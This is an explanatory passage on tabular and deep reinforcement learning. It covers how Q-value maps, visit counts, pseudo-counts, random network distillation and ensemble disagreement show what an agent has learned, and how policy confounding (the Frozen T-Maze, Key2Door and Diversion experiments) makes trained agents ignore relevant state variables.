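In the blocking maze, a barrier separates the start from the goal, and the short way round is on the right. After 1,000 time steps, when the agents have already found this path, the experimenters close it and open a longer one on the left. The agents then get no reward and wander behind the barrier for some time before they find the new opening.

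The earlier example of a wall in (1, 4) shows why recovery is slow even if the agent keeps learning. Each time the agent tries to move right from (1, 3) and hits the wall, the target is 0.9 times the cell's own highest entry, so the entry for "right" falls from 0.81 to 0.729, then to 0.656, and so on. This entry never reaches 0, and the other three are 0, so a greedy agent never tries another direction. With ε = 0.1, the agent steps down on about one move in 40. If it has already learned to go up from the cell below, it then comes straight back, and it has to lower the value of that upward move too before the detour looks better.

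A repeat of the maze experiment, *blocking maze planning*, compared 0, 5 and 50 planning steps. In every case Dyna-Q+, which adds a bonus for moves the agent hasn't tried recently, found a way round the blockage sooner than the version without it. So the delay affects plain Q-learning as well, and extra planning doesn't remove the benefit of the bonus.

In the shortcut maze, the best path at first goes round the left of the barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shorter path on the right and leave the old one open. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent never switches to the shorter path in the remaining 3,000 steps, although Dyna-Q+ does. Planning makes this worse because the agent's model has no opening on the right, so each planning update strengthens the values that lead left. The agent still explores, but it would have to make a long series of exploratory moves toward the gap to find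 it.

The blocked agent at least stops earning reward, so an engineer can see that something is wrong and the agent gets new data from its failures. The agent that misses the shortcut keeps earning reward at the same rate, and every move on its route has the predicted result.

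## What Q-value maps and visit counts show

If the problem is small enough for a table of Q-values, an engineer can look at the table itself instead of relying on the reward. Two maps of the grid help, one showing the agent's estimated return from each cell and the other showing how often the agent has visited it.

### How to draw the two maps

A Q-value map shows each state's highest Q-value at that state's position in the grid, usually with an arrow for the corresponding action. A visit-count map needs a second table, the same size as the Q-table. Each counter in it, N(s, a), starts at 0 and increases by 1 every time the agent takes action a in state s. A state's visit count, N(s), is the sum of its four counters.

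For a worked example, suppose the run along the top row began with a fairly short first episode. The agent wandered through the left and middle of the grid for 26 moves and then entered the goal from (1, 5) on the 27th. It walked along the top row in each of the next 99 episodes, without exploring. As before, all Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The Q-value map then looks like this:

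| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 → | 0.73 → | 0.81 → | 0.90 → | 1 → | goal |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

And these are the visit counts:

| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 100 | goal |
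| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Q-value map shows zero for 24 cells. The visit counts show that the agent visited 12 of them in its first episode and has never entered the other 12.

### Four ways to read a cell

Each cell has a count and a value, which combine in four ways.

| Visit count | Highest Q-value | What it means |
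|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | No longer at its initial value | The agent has been here, and its updates have carried some reward back to the cell |
| Above 0 | Still 0 | The agent has been here, but no update has carried reward back |
| 0 | Still 0 | The agent has no experience of the cell, and the 0 is a placeholder |
| 0 | Not 0 | The value comes from a high initial setting or from a neural network's extrapolation |

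The first three combinations all occur in the example. The fourth would occur if the program had started every entry at 1, because every cell the agent never entered would still show a 1. This case is realistic, since *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) analyses a version of Q-learning that starts every entry at the highest return an episode could give. On a map of such a table, the cells with the highest values may be the ones the agent has learned least about. When a network estimates the values instead of a table, an unvisited state can have any value.

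Readers need both the Q-value map and the visit counts. The Q-value map shows 0 for both (2, 4) and (2, 5), although the agent has visited only one of them. The counts don't show what the agent learned from its visits. It visited (3, 3) three times without learning a value there, but learned the correct value of 1 for (1, 5) in a single visit.

A 0 in a visited cell can also be correct. The true values in this grid are all positive, but in a maze, 0 would be the right value for a dead end that the agent can't leave.

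### The FrozenLake tutorial

Pierré's *Frozenlake benchmark* is a tutorial from Gymnasium, a widely used Python library of reinforcement-learning environments. It trains Q-learning agents on square frozen lakes with 4, 7, 9 and 11 tiles per side. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right without falling into a hole. For each lake, the code plots a Q-value map with arrows, a histogram of the states the agent visited, and a histogram of the actions it took.

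The histograms show that the agents moved down and right more often than up and left, as expected from the goal's position. Pierré also observes that on larger maps the agents visit tiles far from the start less often. Holes probably contribute to this, because a fall ends the episode and sends the agent back to the start. If each tile is frozen with probability 0.9, an agent blindly following one shortest route on the smallest lake crosses five tiles and has roughly a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding holes. On the largest lake it crosses 19 tiles, and the chance falls to about 14%.

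Learning also takes longer on the larger lakes, with agents needing about 300 episodes on the 7×7 map, 800 on the 9×9 map and 1,800 on the 11×11 map. They seem to collect more reward on the 9×9 map than on the 7×7 map, so Pierré suspects that they never found an optimal policy on the smaller one. The reward curves can't show which tiles are responsible.

The code that draws the arrows adds one to a tile only if the tile's highest Q-value is above a tiny positive number. Without this check, a tile where the agent had learned nothing would get an arrow pointing left. All four of its Q-values would be equal, and the function that finds the highest one returns the first in a tie, which in FrozenLake is action 0, "left". A reader would see a definite and often bad policy there, although the agent breaks ties at random.

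This check uses the value rather than the visit count, so it works only if the initial values are 0 and the rewards are not negative. With initial values of 1, every unvisited tile would pass the check and get a false left arrow. Penalties cause the opposite error. In an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning: Tabular Q-Learning*, Cerar (2025) repeats the experiment with a reward of −0.01 for each ordinary step and −10 for falling into a hole. An agent can then try all four moves on a tile and learn a negative value for each, but the tile still gets no arrow. Checking the visit count N(s) instead would avoid both errors.

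The histograms also need careful reading. The code numbers the tiles row by row, so on the 11×11 lake tile 10 is at the right end of the top row and tile 11 is at the left end of the next. They are adjacent in the histogram but ten columns apart on the lake, and the smooth curve over the bars blends their counts. Arranging the counts in a square grid solves this. The code also records the agent's state before each move, so it never counts the goal or the holes, however often the agent enters them. Calculations of the share of tiles visited should leave these tiles out of the total.

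The tutorial trains several agents from scratch on each lake and draws the map from the average of their Q-tables. (Cerar uses 20 runs of 2,000 episodes.) Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide gaps in what any one agent has learned. For example, a 4×4 lake without holes has 20 shortest routes from corner to corner, each passing through 6 of the 15 non-terminal tiles. If 20 agents each learned a different one of these routes and nothing else, the average table would have a positive value, and therefore an arrow, on all 15 tiles, although each agent would have values for only 6. The histograms pool the runs in the same way. To see one agent's gaps, we have to draw that agent's maps separately.

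### What a visit count leaves out

**Untried actions.** The agent in the worked example has visited (1, 5) a hundred times and moved right every time, so its counts for the other three moves there are still 0. Overall, it has visited 17 of the 29 non-terminal cells (59%) but tried only 28 of the 116 cell-move pairs (24%). A map of N(s) therefore makes its experience look more than twice as complete as a map of N(s, a) would. The Q-value map also hides untried moves, since it shows only the highest of the four Q-values in each cell.

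Even N(s, a) doesn't show how much lies beyond an action. The agent moved down from the start only once, though that move opens the way to most of the grid. One visit is enough to learn nearly everything about a move into a wall, but not about this move. *DORA The Explorer* (2018) proposes a counter that reflects the difference. It gives each state-action pair a number E, which shrinks with each visit but also depends on the E of the agent's next action. Without that dependence, each visit multiplies E by 1 − α, where α is a learning rate. Starting from 1 with α = 0.1, three visits leave E at 0.9³ = 0.729, and the logarithm of 0.729 to base 0.9 recovers the count of 3. When E also depends on the next action, a visit counts for less if the action leads to many possible states.

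Training counts help show what the agent might know, but they include everything it did while learning. An agent that took the seven-move detour for a thousand episodes before it found the top row would have large counts in the second row, which its finished policy never visits. To find the final route, and so which part of the agent's knowledge affects its score, an engineer has to run the finished policy with a separate set of counters. In the worked example, these would be zero in all 24 off-route cells.

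The value a visit leaves in the table depends on when the visit happens. All 21 off-route moves in the example took place in the first episode, before there was any value to pass back to earlier states, so the agent's step up from (2, 4) to (1, 4) left a 0 in the table. The same step after training would give the correct value of 0.81.

A visited cell with a value of 0 doesn't always need another visit. If the program had stored the 28 different moves and replayed them until the values settled, all 12 visited off-route cells would have a positive value. Nine of these values would be exactly right, and the other three would be too low because the agent never tried the best move in those cells. From (3, 4), for example, it only went down, and the replayed moves would take it back to the top row by a long route, giving a value of 0.478 instead of 0.729. Plain Q-learning uses each move once and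 then discards it, so in this example it retains nothing from the off-route visits.

### How precise a value is after n visits

In the grid, one visit is enough if the next cell's values are correct. If the results of a move are random, the agent needs many visits, and statistics gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose an evaluator starts n independent episodes from the same state and action, follows a fixed policy, and averages the returns, all of which lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is then within

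w = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

of the true value with a probability of at least 95%. For n = 25, w is about 0.27, so an average of 0.5 is compatible with anything from 0.23 to 0.77. For n = 3 the width is 0.78, which rules out very little. A hundred episodes give 0.14. Halving the width always takes four times as many.

Putting N(s, a) into this formula doesn't, strictly, give the uncertainty of each Q-value, because Q-learning doesn't average complete returns. Its target depends on the next state's entries, which is called bootstrapping. If those entries are wrong, the target is wrong too, and more visits don't help until the entries improve. An agent could step into a blank cell 25 times and get a target of exactly 0 each time. The formula would then allow a true value of at most 0.27, when it might be 0.9.

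The targets also change as the table changes, so they aren't independent samples of one fixed quantity. With a constant learning rate η, the estimate has about the same variance as an average over (2 − η)/η samples, however many visits there have been. Cerar uses a rate of 0.8, which gives 1.5 samples. This is harmless on a lake without slipping, where there is no randomness to average out. On a slippery lake, a visit count of 10,000 would make such an entry look much more reliable than it is.

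A count-based width can be valid for bootstrapped values if the algorithm is designed for it. Jin and colleagues consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. On the t-th visit to a state and action, they add a bonus proportional to

√(H³ι / t)

to the target, where ι is a logarithmic factor. Like the simple formula, this shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. But returns now range up to H, so an average of complete returns would have a width proportional to √(H²/t), and bootstrapping costs another factor of √H.

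The extra factor comes from the learning rate, which is (H + 1)/(H + t) on visit t. For ten-step episodes, it is about 0.31 on the 25th visit, compared with 0.04 for plain averaging. The higher rate gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/H of visits, because the early targets relied on next-state values that were still poor. Jin and colleagues call this choice essential, because earlier guarantees without it needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with H. N(s, a) can therefore support a claim about precision only when combined with the agent's learning rate and initial values.

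### Coverage and entropy

A map with thousands of cells is hard to take in, so researchers often reduce it to a number. Coverage is the share of reachable states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent has visited. It treats one visit like a hundred. The entropy of visits takes the frequencies into account:

H = −Σ_s p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of all steps that the agent spent in s, and H is now the entropy in bits, not the episode length. H is 0 for an agent that stays in one state and log₂ k for one that divides its time equally among k states.

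In the worked example, the agent took 522 steps, 501 of them on the route. Its state coverage is 59%, but the entropy of its visits is only 2.61 bits, as if it had divided its time equally among about six cells. The finished policy has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Both measures are correct, but an evaluator who reports only coverage may suggest that the agent explored fairly widely, and one who reports only entropy may suggest that it hardly left the top row.

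Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, use both measures on human demonstrations. People steered a robot arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape, and a network then learned to imitate them. Some demonstrators saw everything, but for the "blindfolded" ones, software masked the shape of the hole in the camera images, so they had to try different angles. The researchers measured coverage as the arm's rotation about its vertical axis, divided by a full turn. To calculate entropy, they sorted the angles into 20 bins.

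| Demonstrators | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.137 | 3.182 |
| Blindfolded | 0.247 | 3.454 |

The blindfolded demonstrators turned the arm by 89 degrees on average, compared with 49 for the others. The entropies must be in bits, because 20 bins could give at most 3.0 with natural logarithms. They correspond to an even spread over about 11 bins for the blindfolded demonstrators and 9 for the others, so the difference looks much smaller by this measure.

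A robot that learned from blindfolded demonstrators was better at inserting pegs of shapes it had never trained on. However, another experiment in the same work is evidence against the conclusion that higher entropy leads to broader competence. In that experiment, the researchers disturbed the demonstrators' view with random noise of different strengths. The robot trained on square and star-shaped pegs, and the last two columns of the table give its success with two new shapes.

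| Demonstrator's view | Entropy | Demonstrator's success | Robot, plus-shaped peg | Robot, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.17 | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 3.26 | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 3.39 | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 3.46 | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 3.52 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

With the strongest noise, the demonstrations had the second-highest entropy, but the robot did barely better with the plus-shaped peg than after clear demonstrations. People were turning the arm a lot because they couldn't see what they were doing. Entropy measures how widely the visits are spread, so it doesn't distinguish a useful search from fumbling. The figures also come from human demonstrations and cover only one angle of the arm, so they illustrate the measures better than they predict how a reinforcement-learning agent would behave.

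### When there are too many states to count

An agent whose input is a camera image or a game screen may never see exactly the same state twice. Nearly every visit count is then 0 or 1, so the counts don't show whether a state resembles earlier ones. Researchers have developed several substitutes for counts, mostly to reward agents for seeking out new states, but they can also help an evaluator judge how familiar a state is.

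#### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a count from a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states so far. Let ρ be the probability of state x before the model trains on x once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model worked by counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), for N visits to x out of n in total. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

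N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If x made up 3 of 10 visits, ρ is 0.3, ρ′ is 4/11, and the formula returns 3. The advantage is that the model can also assign a probability to a screen it has never seen. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after one observation, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. The agent had already seen enough similar screens to make the new one about as familiar as a screen it had visited twice.

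Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking up, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened and grew with further crossings. It also rose slightly during the second waiting period, when the chicken wasn't crossing, because the screens look partly alike. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was different too. So pseudo-counts are better for ranking states by familiarity than for formulas that require real visit counts.

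The ranking isn't always reliable either. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) tested it in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 42×42 grid that the agent saw only as an image, while the experimenters kept the true visit counts. After 100,000 steps, they compared each method's novelty score with 1/√N, where N is the true count. A pseudo-count from PixelCNN, a neural density model, gave the same score to states visited once and states visited 25 times. The correct scores are 1 and 0.2.

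In their own method, Lobel and colleagues assign a fresh set of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, to every visit and train a network to predict them from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips for that state. The expected square of an average of n flips is 1/n, so the count can be estimated from the network's output. In the grid, these estimates closely matched the true counts. But for a state very different from all earlier ones, the trained part of the network tends to output something close to 0, which the formula converts to a very large count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that such a state begins with a count of about 1. The method also counts only visits to a state, without tracking which moves were tried there, so it would miss the three untried moves in (1, 5).

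#### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, estimate how new a state is without counting visits. They take a network with fixed random parameters and train a second network to reproduce its output in the states the agent visits. The second network makes small errors on states it has been trained on, so a large error suggests a new state.

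A test with images of handwritten digits supports this. The training set mixed zeros with a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of that digit the second network had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it. Ordinary training didn't teach the second network to copy the first one everywhere, which answers the objection that it might make no errors in any state.

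Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what the network has to predict, a network that can't represent the answer, and training that fails to find it. Only the first is a sign of novelty. Their method removes the second and third, because the random network always gives the same output for the same input, and the network trained to predict that output could in principle match it. The fourth remains, so poor training can still make a familiar state look new.

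The error also has no natural unit, so we can't convert an error of 0.3 into a number of visits. In Lobel and colleagues' image grid, the error followed the true counts better than PixelCNN did but scattered widely, and for often-visited states it fell faster than 1/√N. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the scores more consistent by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution. Its analysis treats different states as independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states.

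#### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that differ in their random starting parameters and sometimes in the data they are trained on. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train an ensemble of five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and measure novelty by the variance of their predictions. Because the action is an input, the variance can in principle reveal an untried action in a familiar state.

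Disagreement among the five networks also works as a measure of novelty when outcomes are random. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, a single network's prediction stays wrong half the time, and that error keeps making the outcome look new. With enough data, all five networks predict the average outcome, so they stop disagreeing even though their prediction errors remain.

Ensemble disagreement and random network distillation are closely related. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that for infinitely wide networks, half the mean squared distillation error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among the predictions of K + 1 separately trained networks. The distillation error can therefore be interpreted as a measure of ensemble disagreement. The result also shows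 how noisy a small ensemble is. For a single predicted number, the variance among five networks has a standard deviation of about 71% of its mean. Real networks are finite and learn features that the infinite-width theory leaves out, so the match may be less exact in practice.

In the same theory, the variance depends on which inputs the networks trained on, not on the outputs they learned for them. A low score therefore means that the training data included similar states, but the agent's Q-values there may still be wrong. In the example, the 12 cells that the agent visited without learning any value would have fairly low scores.

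The networks can also agree about states the agent has never visited. Pathak and colleagues expect this in unseen parts of the environment that resemble familiar ones. Five networks trained on the agent's moves in the upper rows of the grid might all correctly predict that "right" moves it one column to the right in row 5 as well. Their disagreement would be close to zero, but the agent would still have no Q-values for row 5. If that row contained a hole, the networks would probably still agree, but their predictions about the hole would be wrong.

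## What neural networks learn when training data come from one route

For unvisited states, a table would still contain its initial 0, but a neural network uses a description of the state to compute Q-values that look ordinary. Their accuracy depends on which parts of the description the network learned to use on the route and how it generalizes what it learned to other states.

### Values for states outside the training data

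Even a very simple function shows the difficulty. Suppose a program estimates the value of moving right as

Q(right) = b + w_r × row + w_c × column

and fits the three parameters to the correct values for the top row (0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1). The best fit is within 0.01 of all five. But the row number is always 1 in these data, so they determine only the sum b + w_r, which comes to 0.561. If all the parameters start at 0, gradient descent splits this sum equally, because b and w_r receive identical updates. In row 5 the estimate then includes five times w_r, and the value of moving right from the bottom left corner comes out at 1.77. The correct value is 0.43, and no return in this grid can exceed 1. Had w_r ended at 0 instead, the estimate for the corner would be 0.65. The two versions agree exactly on the route, so no test there could tell them apart.

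A neural network has many more parameters that the data leave undetermined in this way. In *Fill in the Blanks*, Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) initialize an agent's values from a few successful demonstrations. In the tabular version of their method, entries outside the demonstrations start at zero. They warn that a network may assign far too high a value to unseen states, because its training data consist mainly of successful paths.

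In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks that classify images and text or predict numbers from images. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant, roughly the best single answer for someone who couldn't see the input. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output. The pattern is more regular than one would expect from the usual view, repeated in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that networks make overconfident predictions for unfamiliar states and actions. The pattern had exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and none of the 2023 experiments involved reinforcement learning.

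If a Q-network behaved like this, its estimates far from the route would drift towards the average of its training targets. For moving right along the top row, that average is 0.82, almost twice the correct value in the bottom left corner. Kang and colleagues suggest that designers could make this constant a cautious answer. On a successful route, though, the average is high and looks like an ordinary estimate. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly reports that a network in a reinforcement-learning task gave unseen combinations of familiar elements about the same Q-values as states from its training data.

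Each update to a network can also change its outputs for states that weren't in the training batch, an effect researchers call churn. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states on average, and in about 5% late in training, when the score had stopped changing. Further training on the route may therefore change a correct action in an off-route cell, whereas a table would keep that action until the agent returned to the cell.

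### Policy confounding

Suppose the network's input is the agent's row and column. On the top row, the column alone predicts everything that happens. For example, moving right from column 3 leads to column 4, and moving right from column 5 earns 1. The row never changes, so the network can ignore it and predict just as well. It doesn't need the column to choose actions either, since the best move is "right" in all five cells. A policy that ignores its input and always moves right earns the full 0.656 from the usual start, but from any of the 24 off-route cells it walks to the right-hand wall and pushes against it forever.

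Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this kind of problem policy confounding and define it mathematically. They treat a state as a set of variables, such as row and column. A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict rewards and transitions, for every state s, action a and next state s′:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

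In the grid, a Markov representation must include both row and column. A representation is π-Markov if the equations that define a Markov representation hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. For the top-row policy, the column alone is π-Markov.

A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than the smallest Markov one and may need fewer. If the policy makes the agent stay where it is, the representation needs no variables, because nothing ever changes.

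To define confounding, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from the theory of causal inference. It separates what we would predict after observing a variable from what would happen if someone set that variable by hand. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states and some action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand sides cover only the states the policy visits. On the right-hand sides, do(Φ(s)) fixes the variables that Φ keeps and allows every state that matches them, visited or not. If we observe the top-row agent in column 5, we can predict that moving right will earn 1. If we put the agent in column 5 ourselves, it could be in any of five rows, and moving right earns 1 in only one of them. The two sides differ, so the policy confounds the column-only representation.

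Suau and colleagues prove that confounding must occur whenever a π-Markov representation leaves out a variable that the smallest Markov representation needs. Without confounding, the remaining variables would predict rewards and transitions in every state, not just the ones the policy visits. The representation would then be Markov without the missing variable, which contradicts the assumption that the variable is needed.

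The network can also learn to rely on a variable that has nothing to do with the task. If the input to our grid agent included the number of steps since the start, that number would predict the column exactly, and the network could ignore both coordinates. The prediction would be wrong as soon as the agent started somewhere else.

A table doesn't have this problem, because each full state has its own entries and ordinary tabular learning never merges them. The table may have no information about an off-route cell, but it doesn't use an on-route cell's entries in its place.

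### The Frozen T-Maze

The grid policy could ignore the row because the row never changed. An agent can also stop using a variable that changes between episodes and determines which action is correct. The main example in *Bad Habits* is the Frozen T-Maze, which has a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. The signal then disappears, but the agent always sees its own location and can remember earlier observations. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

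When the agent moves at random, its location doesn't depend on the signal, so it has to remember the colour until the end. A trained agent may always take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then infer the colour from its location, so after the first move it can ignore the signal and still choose correctly every time.

This correlation comes from the policy, since nothing in the maze itself connects upper cells with the green signal. When the agent reaches the green goal under this policy, the expected reward is 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. The shortcut also works only if the two paths don't overlap. The maze has other shortest paths, and an agent that mixed them would still need the signal in any cell where the paths for the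 two colours meet.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. The agent could have made the same moves in the original maze, so the test requires no new skill. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the correct goal, but one that uses only its location will go to the wrong one.

### Key2Door and Diversion

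In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at the beginning of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. It sees only its location, so it must remember whether it has been to the key. But it always starts near the key, so under a good policy it always has the key by the time it nears the door. The test starts the agent in the second-to-last cell without the key.

Diversion shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent crosses a maze with two rows and seven columns, and at every step it observes both coordinates as eight numbers, the first seven for the column and the last for the row. The best path stays in the top row, so the network can ignore the last number. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

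### What happened in the altered mazes

The definitions imply that an agent can ignore a variable without losing reward. To test whether agents do so in practice, Suau and colleagues trained two common algorithms with ten random seeds each. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy gradient method that trains only on recent data from its current policy. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network, trained on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores its most recent steps. The table summarises the returns in the altered mazes.

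| Agent | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | Stays optimal | Stays optimal | Stays optimal |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| DQN, small buffer, final ε of 0.1 | Holds up | Not enough | Holds up |
| PPO, 20% random actions | Holds up | Not enough | Holds up |

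PPO's return in the altered mazes rose at first, then started to fall when the agent committed to one route, while its return in the original mazes stayed high. The agent had been able to handle the altered mazes, and it lost that ability through further training on its own route. A visit count over all of training would still include the early visits that had taught it what to do.

A falling return doesn't by itself show that the agent was ignoring the signal, so Suau and colleagues tested this directly in the Frozen T-Maze. They gave PPO's policy network the same observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and used the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right cell. By 30,000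 steps this effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the effect at the start cell had grown. The agent used the signal to choose a path and then ignored it, as the theory allows.

The buffer results fit the same explanation. DQN's exploration rate fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a buffer of 10,000 contains only data from a policy that no longer explores, while a buffer of 100,000 keeps some exploratory data until step 120,000. So the decline could still appear with the larger buffer in a long enough run.

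The two kinds of randomness in the table keep adding unusual trajectories to the training data. For DQN, the experimenters left ε at 0.1 instead of letting it fall to zero. For PPO, whose exploration rate is harder to fix, they made the environment replace 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. Key2Door is the exception, probably because an agent that starts beside the key would need an unlikely run of random moves to get near the door without the key.

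Suau and colleagues designed these small mazes as teaching examples to expose the problem. The experiments show that standard algorithms can lose knowledge in this way, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in larger or more realistic systems. Suau and colleagues leave that question open, though they interpret some earlier failures in Atari games and robot simulators as special cases of the problem.

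### Training on advantages

PPO's failure is a little surprising because Suau (2025) later argues in *Breaking Habits* that the advantage function (the Q-value minus the value of the state), which PPO normally uses, should protect against policy confounding. In a policy gradient method, each sampled action changes the policy in proportion to a score, which can be either the Q-value or the advantage. Both scores give the same gradient when averaged over unlimited data, so their effects differ only because training uses small batches.

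Suppose the network keeps only Φ(s). Its value estimate then averages over all the states that look alike to it, weighted by how often the policy visits each. Suau shows that the advantage becomes

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of this state-action pair among all pairs that share the same Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The first factor is smaller for more common pairs, so a rare experience with an unusual outcome affects the policy much more than routine experience does.

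Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. The corridor has locations 0 to 6, and the agent starts at location 2. Moving right from location 6 opens the door, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The values in the table hold if the network ignores the key and uses only the location.

| Probability of the best move | Share of visits to location 6 without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
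|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.069 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Under the first policy, for example, the agent has the key and moves right on 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of its visits to location 6. The other combinations of key status and action have an average Q-value of 0.477, so the advantage of moving right with the key is 0.584 × (1 − 0.477), or 0.305.

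With Q-values as the score, each successful attempt to open the door makes "right" more likely at location 6. An attempt without the key scores 0, so it leaves the policy unchanged. With advantages, the same failed attempt greatly reduces the probability of moving right, and successful attempts soon have hardly any effect.

Failed attempts become very rare as the policy improves. When the agent makes the best move 80% of the time, it would have the key on every visit in about 91% of batches, even with 32 visits to location 6 per batch. At that stage, the advantage probably helps mainly by making routine updates so small that they no longer overwrite what the network learned earlier.

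The last row also suggests why random actions didn't help PPO in the original Key2Door. With two possible moves, a well-trained agent that takes 20% of its actions at random still makes the best move 90% of the time. The share of visits without the key then rounds to zero. This comparison is rough because the original corridor differed in some details.

Suau tested the idea in the same three mazes with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, again with ten seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered mazes, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Swapping the relevant variable again showed that, in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal after the start, while the one trained on advantages used it throughout.

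Suau hypothesises that PPO failed in the earlier experiments because most PPO programs normalise the advantages in each batch, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If all the advantages in a batch are tiny, this enlarges them, and routine experience regains its influence. When Suau switched normalisation on, the agents again did poorly in the altered mazes. This supports the hypothesis, although the new experiments also used a higher learning rate and a smaller step penalty.

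Larger batches helped the agents that trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, as we'd expect if the problem is that small batches miss rare cases. They made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze, where the two kinds of agents also took different routes. The agents that trained on Q-values settled on a single path for each colour, while the others kept using several of the equally short paths. This broader experience may itself have kept the signal useful, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the direct effect of the smaller updates.

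The theorem assumes that the agent estimates Q-values for the full state from complete runs. If a network that ignores the key also estimates the Q-values, the theorem no longer holds in this form. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and says that advantages offer no guarantee.

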